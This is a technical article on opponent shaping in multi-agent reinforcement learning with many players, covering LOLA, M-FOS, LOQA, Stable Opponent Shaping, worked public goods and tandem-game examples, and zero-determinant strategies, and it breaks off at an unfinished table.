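# Opponent shaping among many simultaneous learners

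## Background: learning agents, shaping and dilemmas with many players

Opponent shaping is a technique from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent follows a policy, which is a rule that gives every available action a probability in every situation, and adjusts it to collect more reward. An agent is a shaper when it chooses its behaviour for the effect on how other agents learn as well as for the immediate reward. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea and a first algorithm, LOLA. The paper uses "opponent" for convenience to mean any other agent, including one whose interests mostly agree with the shaper's, so "co-player" is more accurate. Most later work has studied two players. When three or more agents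 learn at once, some assumptions behind the two-player results fail, and it is not obvious how much of the technique still works.

### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores −1; if both defect, each scores −2; if only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator −3. Whatever the other player does, defecting scores one point more than cooperating. But when the same two players play repeatedly, they can react to earlier rounds, which makes stable cooperation possible. The best-known strategy for achieving it is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

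Naive learners rarely learn to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A naive learner improves its own payoff step by step while treating the other players' policies as fixed. In the two-player case, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be player 1's expected long-run payoff. At each step, player 1 moves θ₁ a little in the direction that raises V₁, assuming that θ₂ stays fixed, and player 2 does the same for its own payoff. Over 50 training runs with policies that remember one round, Foerster and colleagues found that such pairs averaged −1.98 a round, which is almost constant mutual defection. At the start of training, the two policies barely react to each other, so each learner finds that defection earns a point more and detects no drawback. Each player's defection also helps teach the other to defect, which lowers its own payoff later, but a naive learner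 doesn't account for its effect on the other player's learning.

A shaper can influence what its co-player learns. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two players who begin by choosing at random. If the shaper starts to defect more often after the co-player has defected, defection becomes less valuable to the co-player, which learns to defect less. If the shaper cooperates more often after cooperation, the co-player learns to cooperate more. Continuing in this way brings the shaper close to tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection gains one point immediately (0 instead of −1) and loses two in the next round (−3 instead of −1), so a learner that gives enough weight to the future will stop defecting. For this to work, the co-player only has to keep pursuing its own payoff.

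Two LOLA agents, each trying to shape the other, averaged −1.06 a round in the same experiment and ended up playing tit-for-tat about four times in five. In a separate set of runs, a LOLA agent paired with a naive learner scored −1.28, and the naive learner scored −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would have done, but the LOLA agent gained more.

That last detail is a reason for caution, since nothing in the shaper's objective favours cooperation as such. M-FOS, a later and stronger algorithm introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), learned to exploit naive learners through extortion, a strategy that punishes defection reliably but rewards cooperation only most of the time. The co-player's best reply is still to cooperate, and the extortioner gains from the times it doesn't reciprocate. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping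 Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, M-FOS averaged −0.71, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation, even against a learner that could see its next policy and look for the best response to it.

### Three families of method

LOLA maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the next learning step a naive co-player would take. Since that step depends on the shaper's policy, the shaper can differentiate through it to work out how a small change in its own policy would alter the co-player's update, and how that would affect its own return. Foerster and colleagues derive this for two agents and note that the derivation holds for any number. The method looks only one learning step ahead, and its basic form needs the co-player's parameters. When LOLA agents had to estimate these from observed play, cooperation weakened. In the Coin Game, where taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that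 player two points, the share of own-colour coins fell from around 80% to around 60%, compared with about 50% for indiscriminate collecting. LOLA also assumes that every co-player is a naive learner, which is false when the co-player is also a shaper. *COLA* (2022), which aimed to fix this, describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", meaning that each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

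M-FOS treats shaping as a higher-level game, in which each move is a whole episode of the ordinary game, instead of differentiating through the co-player's updates. The co-player updates its policy after each episode, and the shaper learns by trial and error how to treat it so as to earn the most reward over the entire series. The shaper needs no access to the co-player's parameters and can accept losses now for a better-trained co-player later. SHAPER, a simplified version introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024), uses one network that keeps its memory between episodes and changes its parameters only after a full series, called a trial. Each trial starts with a fresh co-player, so the shaper can practise against many co-players as they learn, while each co-player learns during only one trial. This considerable advantage makes the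 agents' strong performance less surprising. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same arrangement with language models in both roles.

The most recent family of methods shapes the co-player through its estimates of value. LOQA assumes that a co-player picks actions more often the more return it expects from them. The shaper's own behaviour affects those expected returns, so it can influence the co-player's choices without simulating any learning step. This takes less computation. A LOQA agent trained for the Coin Game in two hours, while POLA, a descendant of LOLA, took eight. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a short rule about advantages. An action's advantage is the amount by which it beats what the agent could expect on average in that situation. The shaper multiplies the sum of its own recent advantages by the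 co-player's advantage from the present action. It therefore becomes more likely to benefit the co-player when things have gone well for itself, and to hurt the co-player when they have gone badly. Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's update has this form up to a scaling factor, and that LOLA's has a closely related one under a technical condition on the policies. The families differ considerably in how much computation they need and in what they must know about the co-player, but at least LOLA and LOQA rest on the same reciprocity.

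### Dilemmas with many players

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so it is easier to count cooperators. Let C(j) and D(j) be a player's payoffs for cooperating and defecting, respectively, when j of its co-players cooperate. In the strict sense, an n-player social dilemma is a game in which D(j) > C(j) for every j, so each player always gains by defecting, but C(n−1) > D(0), so all players do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

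Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, use a looser definition. They require that players always prefer their co-players to cooperate, that defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, and that universal cooperation pays more than universal defection. The difference matters for learners because, under the looser definition, a player may earn less than the defectors in its group and still do better by cooperating than by defecting. If it switched to defection, everyone might lose the public good, including the player itself.

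The public goods game is a dilemma in the strict sense. Each of n players may pay an amount c into a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r, where 1 < r < n, and split equally among all players, whether or not they paid. A contributor's marginal return is r/n per unit paid in. Since this is less than one, contributing always costs a player more than it returns to them.

With five players, a contribution of 10 and r = 3, the marginal return is 0.6. If all five contribute, the pool of 50 becomes 150 and each receives 30, a net gain of 20. If nobody contributes, everyone ends at zero. If only one player holds back, the pool of 40 becomes 120 and each player receives 24. The four contributors gain 14 each and the player who held back gains 24. Compared with full contribution, holding back earns that player 4 more and costs each of the others 6.

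That player is free-riding, enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions under which the temptation arises: the benefit to each member depends mainly on what others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than their own contribution returns to them, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others give. Opponent shaping tries to change the third condition by making co-players' future contributions depend on the shaper's conduct and on each other's. David Hume explained in the eighteenth century why free-riding is more tempting in large groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, he wrote, because each knows that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but among a thousand people, everyone looks for a pretext to leave the work to the rest.

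Three more games recur in the experiments. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of shaping with more than two players, used versions of all three, and most of the numbers below come from it. The snowdrift formula comes from *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (Pires and Broom, 2024). V is the value of a cleared road, K is the cost of clearing it, and L is the number of cooperators a threshold game requires.

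| Game | Payoff for cooperating, C(j) | Payoff for defecting, D(j) | When does cooperating pay at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | rc(j+1)/n − c | rcj/n | Never |
| N-player prisoner's dilemma | 2j, plus a constant | 2j + 1, plus the same constant | Never |
| Snowdrift game | V − K/(j+1) | V if j ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | Only if nobody else cooperates |
| Stag hunt | 6(j+1)/n − 3 if j+1 ≥ L, otherwise −3 | 6j/n if j ≥ L, otherwise 0 | Only if the player completes the quota |
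| Tragedy of the commons | 2 if j+1 ≥ L, otherwise −3 | 5 if j ≥ L, otherwise 0 | Only if the player completes the quota |

As in the two-player game, defecting in the N-player prisoner's dilemma adds one point to a player's payoff, and each cooperating co-player adds two. The game resembles a public goods game, but in a public goods game with a fixed r, a contribution is worth less to each other player as the group grows, because more people share it. In Souly and colleagues' version of the dilemma, one player's cooperation is worth two points to each other player regardless of group size.

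In the snowdrift game, a blocked road needs clearing and one volunteer is enough. Those who shovel split the cost, and everybody can then drive. If the benefit of a clear road, V, exceeds the cost of clearing it, K, a player is better off shovelling alone than staying stuck, so universal defection is not stable. The players' conflict is over who does the work, and a shaper that can teach a naive learner to shovel can avoid shovelling itself.

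Threshold games, such as the stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons, reward players only if enough of them cooperate. In a five-player stag hunt with a quota of three, the first and second players to hunt each lose 3. A third raises their own score from 0 to 0.6 by joining, but a fourth would do better to stay at home and share the catch. When everyone defects, a learner that tries cooperating therefore lowers its own score and changes nothing for the others, so small steps never show it the better outcome. The difficulty exists even with two players. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that LOLA agents in a two-player stag hunt tend to settle for a payoff of 1 each when 4 each was available. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that a larger quota generally requires more coordination.

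The name "tragedy of the commons" usually refers to the depletion of a shared resource, such as a pasture or a fishery. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, restraint in that case mostly benefits those who keep using the resource, whereas in the threshold version it benefits everyone equally.

### What changes with the third player

Retaliation in a two-player game hits only the player who provoked it, but in a group it cannot be targeted this way. Suppose one of the four contributors in the five-player public goods game responds to the free-rider by withholding its own 10 in the next round. The free-rider loses 6, but so does each of the three players who contributed in both rounds. The retaliator saves 10 and forgoes 6, for a net gain of 4, the same as the gain from free-riding. Because retaliating and free-riding are the same action, a bystander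 that reacts only to the number of contributors will treat the retaliation as a new defection and may respond in kind.

One agent's influence over another can shrink as the group grows. Among five players, the 6 that one retaliator takes away is more than the 4 that the free-rider gained. Among fifty players with the same r, the free-rider gains 9.4 by holding back and each retaliator takes away only 0.6, so it takes sixteen retaliators to cancel the gain from one defection. In general, it takes n/r − 1 retaliators, rounded up. In the N-player prisoner's dilemma of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, a lone retaliator takes away two points against a gain of one at any group size. Results from one of these games therefore do not automatically apply to the other, even though both are called social dilemmas. Learning dilutes influence further, since a naive learner adapts to the combined behaviour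 of all its co-players, and one shaper's rewards may be a small part of what it experiences. Hilbe and colleagues acknowledge the usual view that individual influence fades in large groups, but argue that it underrates what a single player can enforce.

Shaping can benefit the group but leave the shaper worse off. Suppose that a shaper in the group of five gets the free-rider to contribute, and every player then receives 6 more per round. If the shaping effort reduces the shaper's payoff by 8 per round, the shaper loses 2 per round overall, while the three bystanders gain 18 between them without doing any shaping. Each bystander therefore has reason to cooperate in the game but leave the shaping to somebody else, which is known as second-order free-riding. The problem hardly arises with two players, because there is nobody else to do the shaping.

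A group may also contain several shapers. In two-player experiments, a pair of M-FOS agents learned to cooperate when Lu and colleagues paired them first with naive learners and only gradually with each other. In a larger group, shapers can influence naive learners as well as one another. In a threshold game, two shapers might fill a quota that neither could fill alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, they might find it more profitable to exploit the same naive learners together, though having more shapers leaves fewer players to exploit.

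## Gradient-based shaping with N players: the mathematics

LOLA is the easiest shaping algorithm to write down for a group, and the resulting formula lets us calculate how much influence a shaper has and how fast that influence shrinks as the group grows.

### The N-player LOLA update

Let θᵢ be agent i's policy parameters, θ₋ᵢ those of all its co-players, and Vᵢ agent i's expected long-run payoff. A LOLA agent maximises

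Vᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ + Δθ₋ᵢ), where Δθⱼ = α∇ⱼVⱼ for every co-player j.

The symbol ∇ⱼ stands for the gradient with respect to θⱼ, the direction in which a change in j's parameters raises a quantity fastest, and α is the co-players' step size. Agent i therefore judges its policy against the co-players as they will be after one more naive learning step. If α is small, a first-order Taylor expansion turns the objective into

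Vᵢ + α Σⱼ (∇ⱼVᵢ)ᵀ ∇ⱼVⱼ.

The sum runs over the n − 1 co-players, and ᵀ marks a transpose. Each summand is what agent i gains or loses from one learning step by j. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, differentiate this expression with respect to θᵢ. Written for payoffs instead of their losses, the direction in which agent i moves is

∇ᵢVᵢ + α Σⱼ (∇ᵢ∇ⱼVᵢ)ᵀ ∇ⱼVⱼ + α Σⱼ (∇ᵢ∇ⱼVⱼ)ᵀ ∇ⱼVᵢ.

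A naive learner would follow ∇ᵢVᵢ alone. The sum containing ∇ᵢ∇ⱼVᵢ is the look-ahead term, which adapts agent i to the steps it expects its co-players to take, treating those steps as fixed. The sum containing ∇ᵢ∇ⱼVⱼ is the shaping term, through which agent i tries to change those steps. Foerster and colleagues dropped the look-ahead term to concentrate on shaping, while Letcher and colleagues kept it for reasons discussed below.

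Each co-player j contributes a product of two factors to the shaping term. The factor ∇ᵢ∇ⱼVⱼ measures how much j's next learning step changes when i changes its policy slightly. The factor ∇ⱼVᵢ measures how much i's payoff changes when j changes its policy slightly. If either factor is zero, j adds nothing to the term. If j's cooperation benefits i, the term moves i's policy in the direction that makes cooperation more attractive to j. The payoff of j enters only because j learns from it, so the formula gives no added weight to outcomes that are good for j.

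To compute all this, agent i needs every co-player's current policy, payoff function, learning rule and step size. The number of terms grows only in proportion to n − 1, but the size of each policy grows exponentially with n. With two players who remember one round, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With n players there are 2ⁿ outcomes, so a policy needs 2ⁿ + 1 probabilities, which is 17 for four players and 1,025 for ten. A policy needs only 2n + 1 if it depends only on the player's own last move and the number of co-players who cooperated, but then the player can't tell co-players apart.

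Agents that cannot calculate the derivatives exactly must estimate them from play. The estimate that Foerster and colleagues use for ∇ᵢ∇ⱼVⱼ is correct on average but noisy, and the noise hurts even with two players. LOLA agents played tit-for-tat in 66% of cases when they sampled the derivatives, compared with 81% when they used exact ones. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* lists the high variance of these second derivatives among LOLA's main limitations. The variance should be worse in a group, since j's payoff also varies with the actions of the other n − 2 players. Souly and colleagues nevertheless ran a sampled version of LOLA in groups of three to five.

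Shaping may be possible with less computation than LOLA requires. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proves that the split into a direct term and a shaping term holds for any internal state that a co-player updates by a differentiable rule. LOLA is the special case in which that state is the co-player's full set of parameters. A shaper that models only a co-player's beliefs has far fewer quantities to differentiate. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) spells out the N-player rule for Advantage Alignment, which avoids second derivatives and adds one product of advantages per co-player.

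LOLA's formula also omits two effects that arise only with three or more players. The first is the joint effect of several co-players' steps, because a first-order expansion treats each step as if the other co-players' policies were fixed. Suppose a stag hunt is two hunters short of its quota and both missing players rarely hunt. A small step towards hunting by one of them is worth little to agent i, while a large move by both would be worth a lot. The difference appears only in the order-α² terms, which the expansion discards. The second effect is indirect influence. Agent i may change j's policy, and j's new policy may change what k learns, but this takes two learning steps and LOLA's formula includes only one.

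### A public goods game in two rounds

How quickly does a shaper's influence fade? The following example is the author's own illustration, with payoffs simple enough to differentiate by hand. Consider first a single round of the public goods game, in which player i contributes an amount xᵢ:

Vᵢ = (r/n)(x₁ + … + xₙ) − xᵢ.

The gradient of Vⱼ with respect to j's own contribution is r/n − 1, which is negative and does not depend on what anyone else contributes. The factor ∇ᵢ∇ⱼVⱼ is therefore zero, and so is the shaping term. Player i gains r/n from each unit j contributes, but nothing i does in this game can change how j learns. The look-ahead term is also zero, so a LOLA agent learns exactly as a naive learner does, and everyone stops contributing.

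Shaping becomes possible once players can react. Add a second round, discounted by a factor δ between 0 and 1, in which player i contributes wᵢ times the average that its co-players contributed in round one. With wᵢ = 0 the player ignores what the others did, and with wᵢ = 1 it matches them. Each player now learns two numbers, xᵢ and wᵢ. The gradient on j's first-round contribution becomes

r/n − 1 + δ(r/n) × (the average w of j's co-players).

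If j contributes one more unit, each co-player k gives wₖ/(n − 1) more in round two, and j gets back r/n of every unit given. So player i can make contributing more attractive to j by raising wᵢ. Player i's influence on j's learning is the derivative of j's gradient with respect to wᵢ, which is δr/(n(n − 1)).

Suppose every w starts at 0, so no player reacts to another yet. A unit contributed by j is then worth r/n to i. Multiplying the two factors gives αδr²/(n²(n − 1)) for one co-player, and summing over all n − 1 co-players gives a shaping term of αδr²/n², which is αδ times the square of the marginal return. The table shows this term for two ways of enlarging the group, one with r fixed at 1.6 and one with the marginal return fixed at 0.8.

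| Players, n | Multiplier, r | Marginal return, r/n | Influence on each co-player, in units of δ | Shaping term, in units of αδ | wᵢ that a lone shaper must exceed, if δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.16 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.018 | 0.0256 | 47.25 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.089 | 0.64 | 2.25 |

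When the group grows from two players to ten, the shaping term shrinks by a factor of 25 if r is fixed, but does not change if the marginal return is fixed. Dilution therefore depends on how payoffs scale with group size, not just on group size itself. A profit-sharing scheme behaves like the game with r fixed. Clean air, which everyone can enjoy in full, behaves like the game with a fixed marginal return, as does the N-player prisoner's dilemma of Souly and colleagues.

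However, even with a fixed marginal return, player i's influence on any single co-player falls from 0.8 to 0.089, because i has only one reaction to divide among nine co-players instead of one. The total influence stays constant, but a naive learner starts to contribute more only when its own gradient turns positive, and many small nudges may leave every co-player's gradient negative. If i is the only player who reacts, the gradients turn positive once wᵢ exceeds (n − 1)(1 − r/n)/(δr/n), which gives the table's last column. At a marginal return of 0.8, a lone shaper in a group of four has to return at least three quarters of what it saw the others give. In a group of ten, it has to return more than twice as much as they gave. If it can't return more than they gave, it can get its co-players to learn to contribute more only in groups of up to four.

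Several shapers can jointly encourage j to contribute, because j's incentive depends on the average w of its co-players. At a marginal return of 0.8, an average above 0.25 is enough in a group of any size. With r fixed at 1.6, the average would have to exceed 1.5 among four players and 5.25 among ten, so even a group of perfect matchers could not make contributing worthwhile within two rounds. A longer game would lower the required average, because one early contribution could then lead to several rounds of matching.

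Reacting also lowers player i's own payoff. If the co-players contributed x̄ on average in round one, each unit increase in wᵢ loses player i a net δ(1 − r/n)x̄, while bystanders who don't react benefit from whatever contributions i elicits. Without the look-ahead term, a LOLA agent will start to reciprocate only if α(r/n)² is greater than (1 − r/n)x̄. For α = 0.1, x̄ must be below 0.32 at a marginal return of 0.8, and below about 0.003 at a marginal return of 0.16. The agent starts to reciprocate only when its co-players contribute this little because it weighs the full loss from reciprocating against the effect of a single learning step. A shaper with a longer horizon would value the same reaction more highly.

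The look-ahead term adds αδ(1 − r/n)² to the gradient on wᵢ, because the co-players are about to contribute less and the agent will therefore lose less by matching them. At a marginal return of 0.8, this term is 0.04αδ, which is small beside the shaping term of 0.64αδ. In the ten-player group with r = 1.6, it is 0.71αδ, and the shaping term is 0.026αδ. The LOLA agent in that group differs from a naive learner almost entirely because it anticipates its co-players' updates, rather than because it influences them. An experimenter who saw the two behave differently in a large group could not conclude that the LOLA agent was shaping anybody.

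### What Stable Opponent Shaping guarantees

An update rule does not guarantee that learning converges. Letcher and colleagues study convergence in differentiable games, in which each of n players has a smooth loss (a payoff with its sign reversed) that depends on everyone's parameters. A fixed point is a point where each player's own gradient is zero, so naive learners would stay put. It is stable if the matrix H, which collects the derivatives of all players' gradients with respect to all parameters, is positive semidefinite there. With a single player, this is the usual second-derivative condition for a local minimum of the loss.

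LOLA agents may move away from a fixed point at which no player could improve its own payoff by a small change. The look-ahead term contains ∇ⱼVⱼ, which is zero at such a point, but the shaping term contains ∇ⱼVᵢ, the effect of j's policy on another player's payoff, which is usually not zero. Games in which all players have the same payoff are an exception, because ∇ⱼVᵢ and ∇ⱼVⱼ are then identical, so both are zero at the fixed point.

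Letcher and colleagues constructed the tandem game to show that the problem is real. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push with forces x and y. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, so each would like to pedal forwards, but both suffer if the forces fail to cancel. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with losses that sum to zero. With α = 0.1, LOLA agents settle where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. They end up worse off than naive learners because each rider pushes harder, expecting the other to give way, and neither does.

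Letcher and colleagues first consider removing the shaping term while keeping the look-ahead term, which gives LookAhead, an algorithm that goes back to work by Zhang and Lesser in 2010. They prove that in every differentiable game, with any number of players, LookAhead converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to that point, the step size is small enough, and H is invertible there. It also almost surely avoids strict saddles, which are fixed points with at least one direction leading away from them.

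Naive learning has no such guarantee. Suppose one player's loss is xy and the other's is −xy. Each step of naive learning multiplies the players' squared distance from the origin by 1 + α², so they spiral outwards. With LookAhead the factor is 1 − α² + α⁴, which is below one for any α between 0 and 1, so they spiral inwards. The general proof uses the same effect. Around a stable fixed point, the players' gradients pull them inwards in some directions and only rotate them in others. The look-ahead term adds an inward pull in the directions where there is only rotation.

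LookAhead, however, doesn't shape its opponents. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LookAhead agents mostly defected, as naive learners do. Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, therefore multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, which makes it LOLA at p = 1 and LookAhead at p = 0. At every step, SOS calculates p by two rules and uses the smaller value. One rule caps p so that the players' joint step never points against the LookAhead step. The other makes p shrink to zero as the players' gradients do, so that shaping fades out near a fixed point. With these rules SOS keeps LookAhead's local guarantees, and if it converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game. In experiments with two players, it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA did, and in the tandem game it reached the fixed points that LOLA overshoots.

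These theorems are unusual in covering any number of players, but they assume that all n players run the same algorithm. In SOS the players also use the same p, which depends on every player's gradients. The theorems therefore do not apply to one shaper among naive learners. They are also local, and they do not cover a linear public goods game, because no player's gradient is ever zero there and universal defection lies at the edge of the permitted range.

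The guarantees also don't address welfare, because the definition of a stable fixed point does not compare payoffs. The theorem holds even if the players converge to a bad equilibrium. In the two-player stag hunt of Qiao and colleagues, SOS earned 0.90 per player when 4 was available, no better than LOLA. In the tandem game, if the riders settle at x + y = 0.5 with equal forces, each has a loss of −0.25, which is better than the zero they average under SOS. This isn't a fixed point, because either rider could gain by pushing a little harder. Qiao and colleagues reached it only by having each rider minimize the other's loss as well as its own.

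### When every player is a shaper

The tandem riders fail because each assumes the other is a naive learner, when the other is also adding a shaping term. With n players, agent i has n − 1 co-players, each trying to shape n − 1 others. Agent i's forecast therefore leaves out (n − 1)² attempts at shaping, which is one attempt with two players, nine with four and 81 with ten.

Adding riders to the tandem shows how much damage this can do. (The calculation is again the author's own.) Let rider i's loss be the square of the total force minus 2xᵢ. Naive learners rest where the total force is 1, however many riders there are. LOLA agents rest where it equals

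(1 − 2α(n − 1)) / (1 − 4α(n − 1)).

This is the two-player formula of Letcher and colleagues with α(n − 1) in place of α, because each rider expects every one of the others to give way. For α = 0.1, the total force is 1.33 with two riders and 3 with three. The average loss with three riders is then 7, compared with 1/3 at the naive resting point. With four riders, they no longer settle at any point, and starting from rest they push harder without limit. The shaping term becomes too strong here, the reverse of the dilution in the public goods game with r fixed, where it becomes too weak to matter.

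LookAhead can also diverge in the same game, although it does not shape. Its fixed points attract only while α is below 1/(2(n − 1)), so with α = 0.1 it diverges when there are seven or more riders. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a sufficiently small step, but how small the step must be can depend on the group size. LOLA's shaping term is proportional to α, so reducing α to keep a larger group stable also weakens the shaper's influence.

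One remedy is to assume that the co-players are LOLA agents rather than naive learners, but Foerster and colleagues found no benefit from this in the prisoner's dilemma. A second-order LOLA agent scored −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, which scored −1.14, while two ordinary LOLA agents scored −1.04 each. The second-order agent's model of its co-player is also false if the co-player is second-order too, and the same problem recurs at every higher order. According to *COLA*, raising the order doesn't always help, since the updates can diverge as it increases, and SOS doesn't remove the inconsistency.

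COLA uses a neural network to search directly for a pair of update rules, each based on a correct model of the other. The search requires both players' true payoffs, parameters and gradients. An n-player version would have to find n rules, each based on a correct model of all the others and taking the whole group's parameters as input.

*Polymatrix Competitive Gradient Descent* (Ma, Letcher and colleagues, 2021) achieves a form of mutual consistency for any number of players. At every step, its algorithm approximates the game near the current parameters by a sum of interactions between pairs of players. It then solves a system of linear equations to find the Nash equilibrium of this simpler game, a set of steps in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Agents trained this way beat those trained by several other gradient methods in Snake and in simulated soccer.

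But consistency doesn't guarantee shaping. Competitive gradient descent, the two-player algorithm that Ma and colleagues generalise, ended in mutual defection in Qiao and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments. The pairwise approximation also leaves out any effect that requires three players to move together, as a quota does. Qiao and colleagues expect their own method to have trouble with three or more players too, because it estimates how a co-player's goodwill responds to one's own, and in a group a co-player may be responding to several others at once.

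Several shapers do not always interfere with one another. In the two-round public goods game, their reactions add up and can achieve what no single player could, because reactions that reward contributions reinforce one another. In the tandem game, by contrast, each rider tries to make the others bear the loss from its own preference.

### Longer horizons and other update rules

Some of LOLA's weaknesses come from looking only one learning step ahead, and a longer horizon should help especially with indirect influence. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced Meta-MAPG, which follows all n agents through a chain of learning steps. In it, Kim, Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient of an agent's later payoff with respect to its initial policy has three parts. The first is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, the own-learning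 part, covers how the initial policy affects the agent's own later learning. The third, the peer-learning part, covers how it affects the co-players' learning, and corresponds to LOLA's shaping term summed over the whole chain. During training the algorithm needs the co-players' parameters or an estimate of them, but afterwards the agent learns from its own observations and rewards.

Kim and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of a gradient-based shaper with more than one co-player, using three-player and four-player rock-paper-scissors. As the number of players grew, the co-players moved faster towards choosing each action a third of the time, which leaves nothing to exploit. Results worsened for every method, though Meta-MAPG still did better than a version without the peer-learning part. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the experiment cannot isolate it, because the number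 of possible outcomes also rises from 9 with two players to 81 with four, which makes learning harder for other reasons. Rock-paper-scissors is also purely competitive, so the result has little bearing on whether a shaper could bring about cooperation.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice between good and bad equilibria, which the SOS theorems leave open. Ordinary policy gradient converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, and Shcherbinin and colleagues ask whether shaping can enlarge the region from which learners reach a preferred equilibrium. Their analysis of Meta-MAPG holds for any number of players. At a Nash equilibrium, the own-learning part vanishes but the peer-learning part generally doesn't, so selection comes from the peer-learning part. That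 part also shifts the point where learning settles away from the equilibrium, by an amount proportional to the strength of shaping, a problem LOLA also has. They therefore propose shaping early in training and then phasing it out, so that ordinary learning can converge to the equilibrium itself.

The enlargement requires the correction to pull inwards, near the preferred equilibrium, from every direction in the space of all players' parameters. Each additional player adds directions in which this could fail, and nothing guarantees in general that the correction points towards the equilibrium with the higher welfare. It did in a two-player stag hunt, where learners reached mutual cooperation from 42.6% of starting points, compared with 27.0% without shaping. Removing the peer-learning part eliminated the gain. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative runs rose from 8% to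 37%. There was almost no evidence of a benefit with neural-network policies. In a cooperative cooking game, the typical run scored zero under every method, and the highest average depended on a single run out of 25.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that gradients taken through a long chain of learning steps can explode, and that the problem is worse when the chain passes through other agents' learning. Their algorithm, DUOS, doesn't differentiate through anyone's learning. It tries random variations of an update rule and reinforces those that raise the agent's payoff over a whole lifetime of learning. The trained rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs, so it doesn't need the co-players' parameters, which are one of LOLA's most demanding requirements in a group. It still ranked first on average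 in a tournament against established shaping methods, but all the games had two players. In the matrix games, the rule takes a separate set of inputs for each possible outcome of the previous round, so its inputs would also grow as 2ⁿ unless there were some way to summarise what the others did.

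## What one player or an alliance can enforce in a repeated group game

A player who follows a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy can guarantee a certain relation between payoffs whatever the others do. Unlike a gradient-based shaper, the player therefore needs no knowledge of how its co-players learn. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered these strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 2012, and the name refers to a determinant that vanishes in their proof. In 2014 Hilbe and colleagues extended the theory to symmetric social dilemmas with any number of players. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* extended Press and Dyson's method to reach similar results for the public goods game.

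### Forcing a relation between payoffs

A player with a ZD strategy cooperates with a probability that depends only on its own move in the last round and on how many co-players cooperated in that round. The simplest example is proportional tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates with probability j/(n−1) if j of its n−1 co-players cooperated in the last round. With two players, this is ordinary tit-for-tat.

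Payoffs in the public goods game differ only by how much each player has contributed. In the long run, a player using proportional tit-for-tat contributes as often as its co-players do on average, so it earns exactly their average payoff. If two of its four co-players always contribute and the other two never do, it contributes half the time. The co-players can't prevent this, because the player copies any change in their average contribution one round later.

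The general construction works the same way. Let u be the player's payoff in a given round and ū the average payoff of its co-players in that round. The player starts from 1 if it has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected. To get its probability of cooperating in the next round, it adds

φ[su + (1 − s)l − ū],

where l, s and φ are constants that it picked beforehand. Over many rounds, these adjustments must nearly cancel on average, because they add up to the difference between the player's last and first probabilities of cooperating, which can't exceed one. The average of the bracket therefore approaches zero. With π and π̄ for the long-run averages of u and ū, this gives

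π̄ = sπ + (1 − s)l.

The relation holds whatever the co-players do, even if they remember the whole game, learn, shape their opponents or conspire. After M rounds, the two sides of the relation differ by at most 1/(φM). In a public goods game with contributions of 10, for example, a player using proportional tit-for-tat has an average payoff within 0.1 of its co-players' after 100 rounds.

The baseline l is what each player would earn if all used the same ZD strategy. The slope s is how much the co-players' average payoff rises when the player's own payoff rises by one. The parameter φ affects only how fast payoffs settle. Hilbe and colleagues single out four classes of ZD strategy. As in the dilemmas above, D(0) is the payoff when everyone defects and C(n−1) is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

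| Class | Baseline l | Slope s | What the co-players earn on average |
|---|---|---|---|
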